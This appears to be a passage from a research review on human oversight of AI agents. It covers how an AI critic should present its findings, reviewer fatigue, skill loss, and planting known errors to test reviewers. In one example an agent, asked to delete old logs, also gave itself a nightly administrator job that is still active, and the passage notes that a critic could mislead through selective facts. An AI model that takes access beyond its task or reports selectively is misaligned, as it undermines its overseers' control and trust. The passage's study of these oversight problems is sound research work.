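|---|---|
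| "Step 7 is power-seeking. The agent gave itself lasting administrator access." | "You asked for the deletion of logs over 30 days old. Step 5 deleted them. Step 7 created a job that runs every night as administrator and is still active." |

The second version gives the engineer facts to check and allows for an explanation the critic could not know, such as that the team had wanted a nightly clean-up anyway. However, the critic can also steer the reader by choosing which facts to include. If the engineer had approved the job in an earlier message and the critic left that out, the list would be misleading even though every statement in it was true.

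In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some people became falsely confident and accepted wrong answers because the display showed supporting evidence for everything they could think of. That evidence came from the agent's own record. A judge agent that examines the system independently might supply less one-sided evidence.

Leaving out the verdict could also make a hurried reader miss a problem. A developer who skims might pass over a neutral description of a scheduled job but stop at the word "power-seeking". The best format may therefore depend on how much time the reader has and how often the critic raises false alarms.

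Another option is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. It should protect independent judgement, but reviewers have to read the run without help first, which removes most of the time savings a critique could offer. It would therefore suit a small sample of important runs better than everyday review.

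### Whether agents wear down the people who review them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a broader argument, that the way developers build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It has four steps:

1. Agents produce more material than a person can follow and repeatedly ask for approval.
2. People cope by skimming and approving.
3. Because people do less of the underlying work, they lose the skills they need to judge it.
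4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward plans and summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens later reviews further.

The third step is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine becomes able to do more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare failures that a person has to handle.

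The first two steps fit what the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues. The third is less certain for agents, because much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from chatbots. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects. But the experiment tested 36 people only once, so it can't show how skills change over years. The results do suggest that losing programming skill would matter, because advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of defects that beginners did. The fourth step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possible feedback loop and do not measure it.

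Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, starting with the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The reply is that better tools are necessary but not enough, because explanations can be wrong or lead people to settle on an opinion too early, and no display prevents fatigue. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study supports this reply, since the improved display raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors.

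The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet built such agents, and that training on human preferences also depends on people's judgement, which may be getting worse.

A fourth objection, which they don't discuss, is that an automated reviewer may already be better than people at approving single actions. Anthropic's classifier blocked many more dangerous commands than the people in its trial refused. If that holds in ordinary use, there is little reason to have people approve routine commands. The objection is weaker when the right decision depends on what the owner wants.

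Dividing the work this way would fit several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals. They suggest using automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, limiting what an agent may do without approval, and letting people review a completed unit of work all at once. But the division could also make Bainbridge's problem worse, because people would see only the hardest cases, without the everyday practice that might prepare them.

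Planting known errors in an agent's work would give reviewers some practice and measure how many problems they catch. If one run in 1,000 contained serious misconduct, an engineer who reviewed 20 runs a week would see about one real case a year, far too few to measure what share the engineer catches. Planting an error in one run out of 50 would add about 20 cases a year. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff performance. Dissanayake and colleagues' small comparison also suggests that people relax quickly after a failure, in which case planted errors may do more to measure attention than to maintain it.
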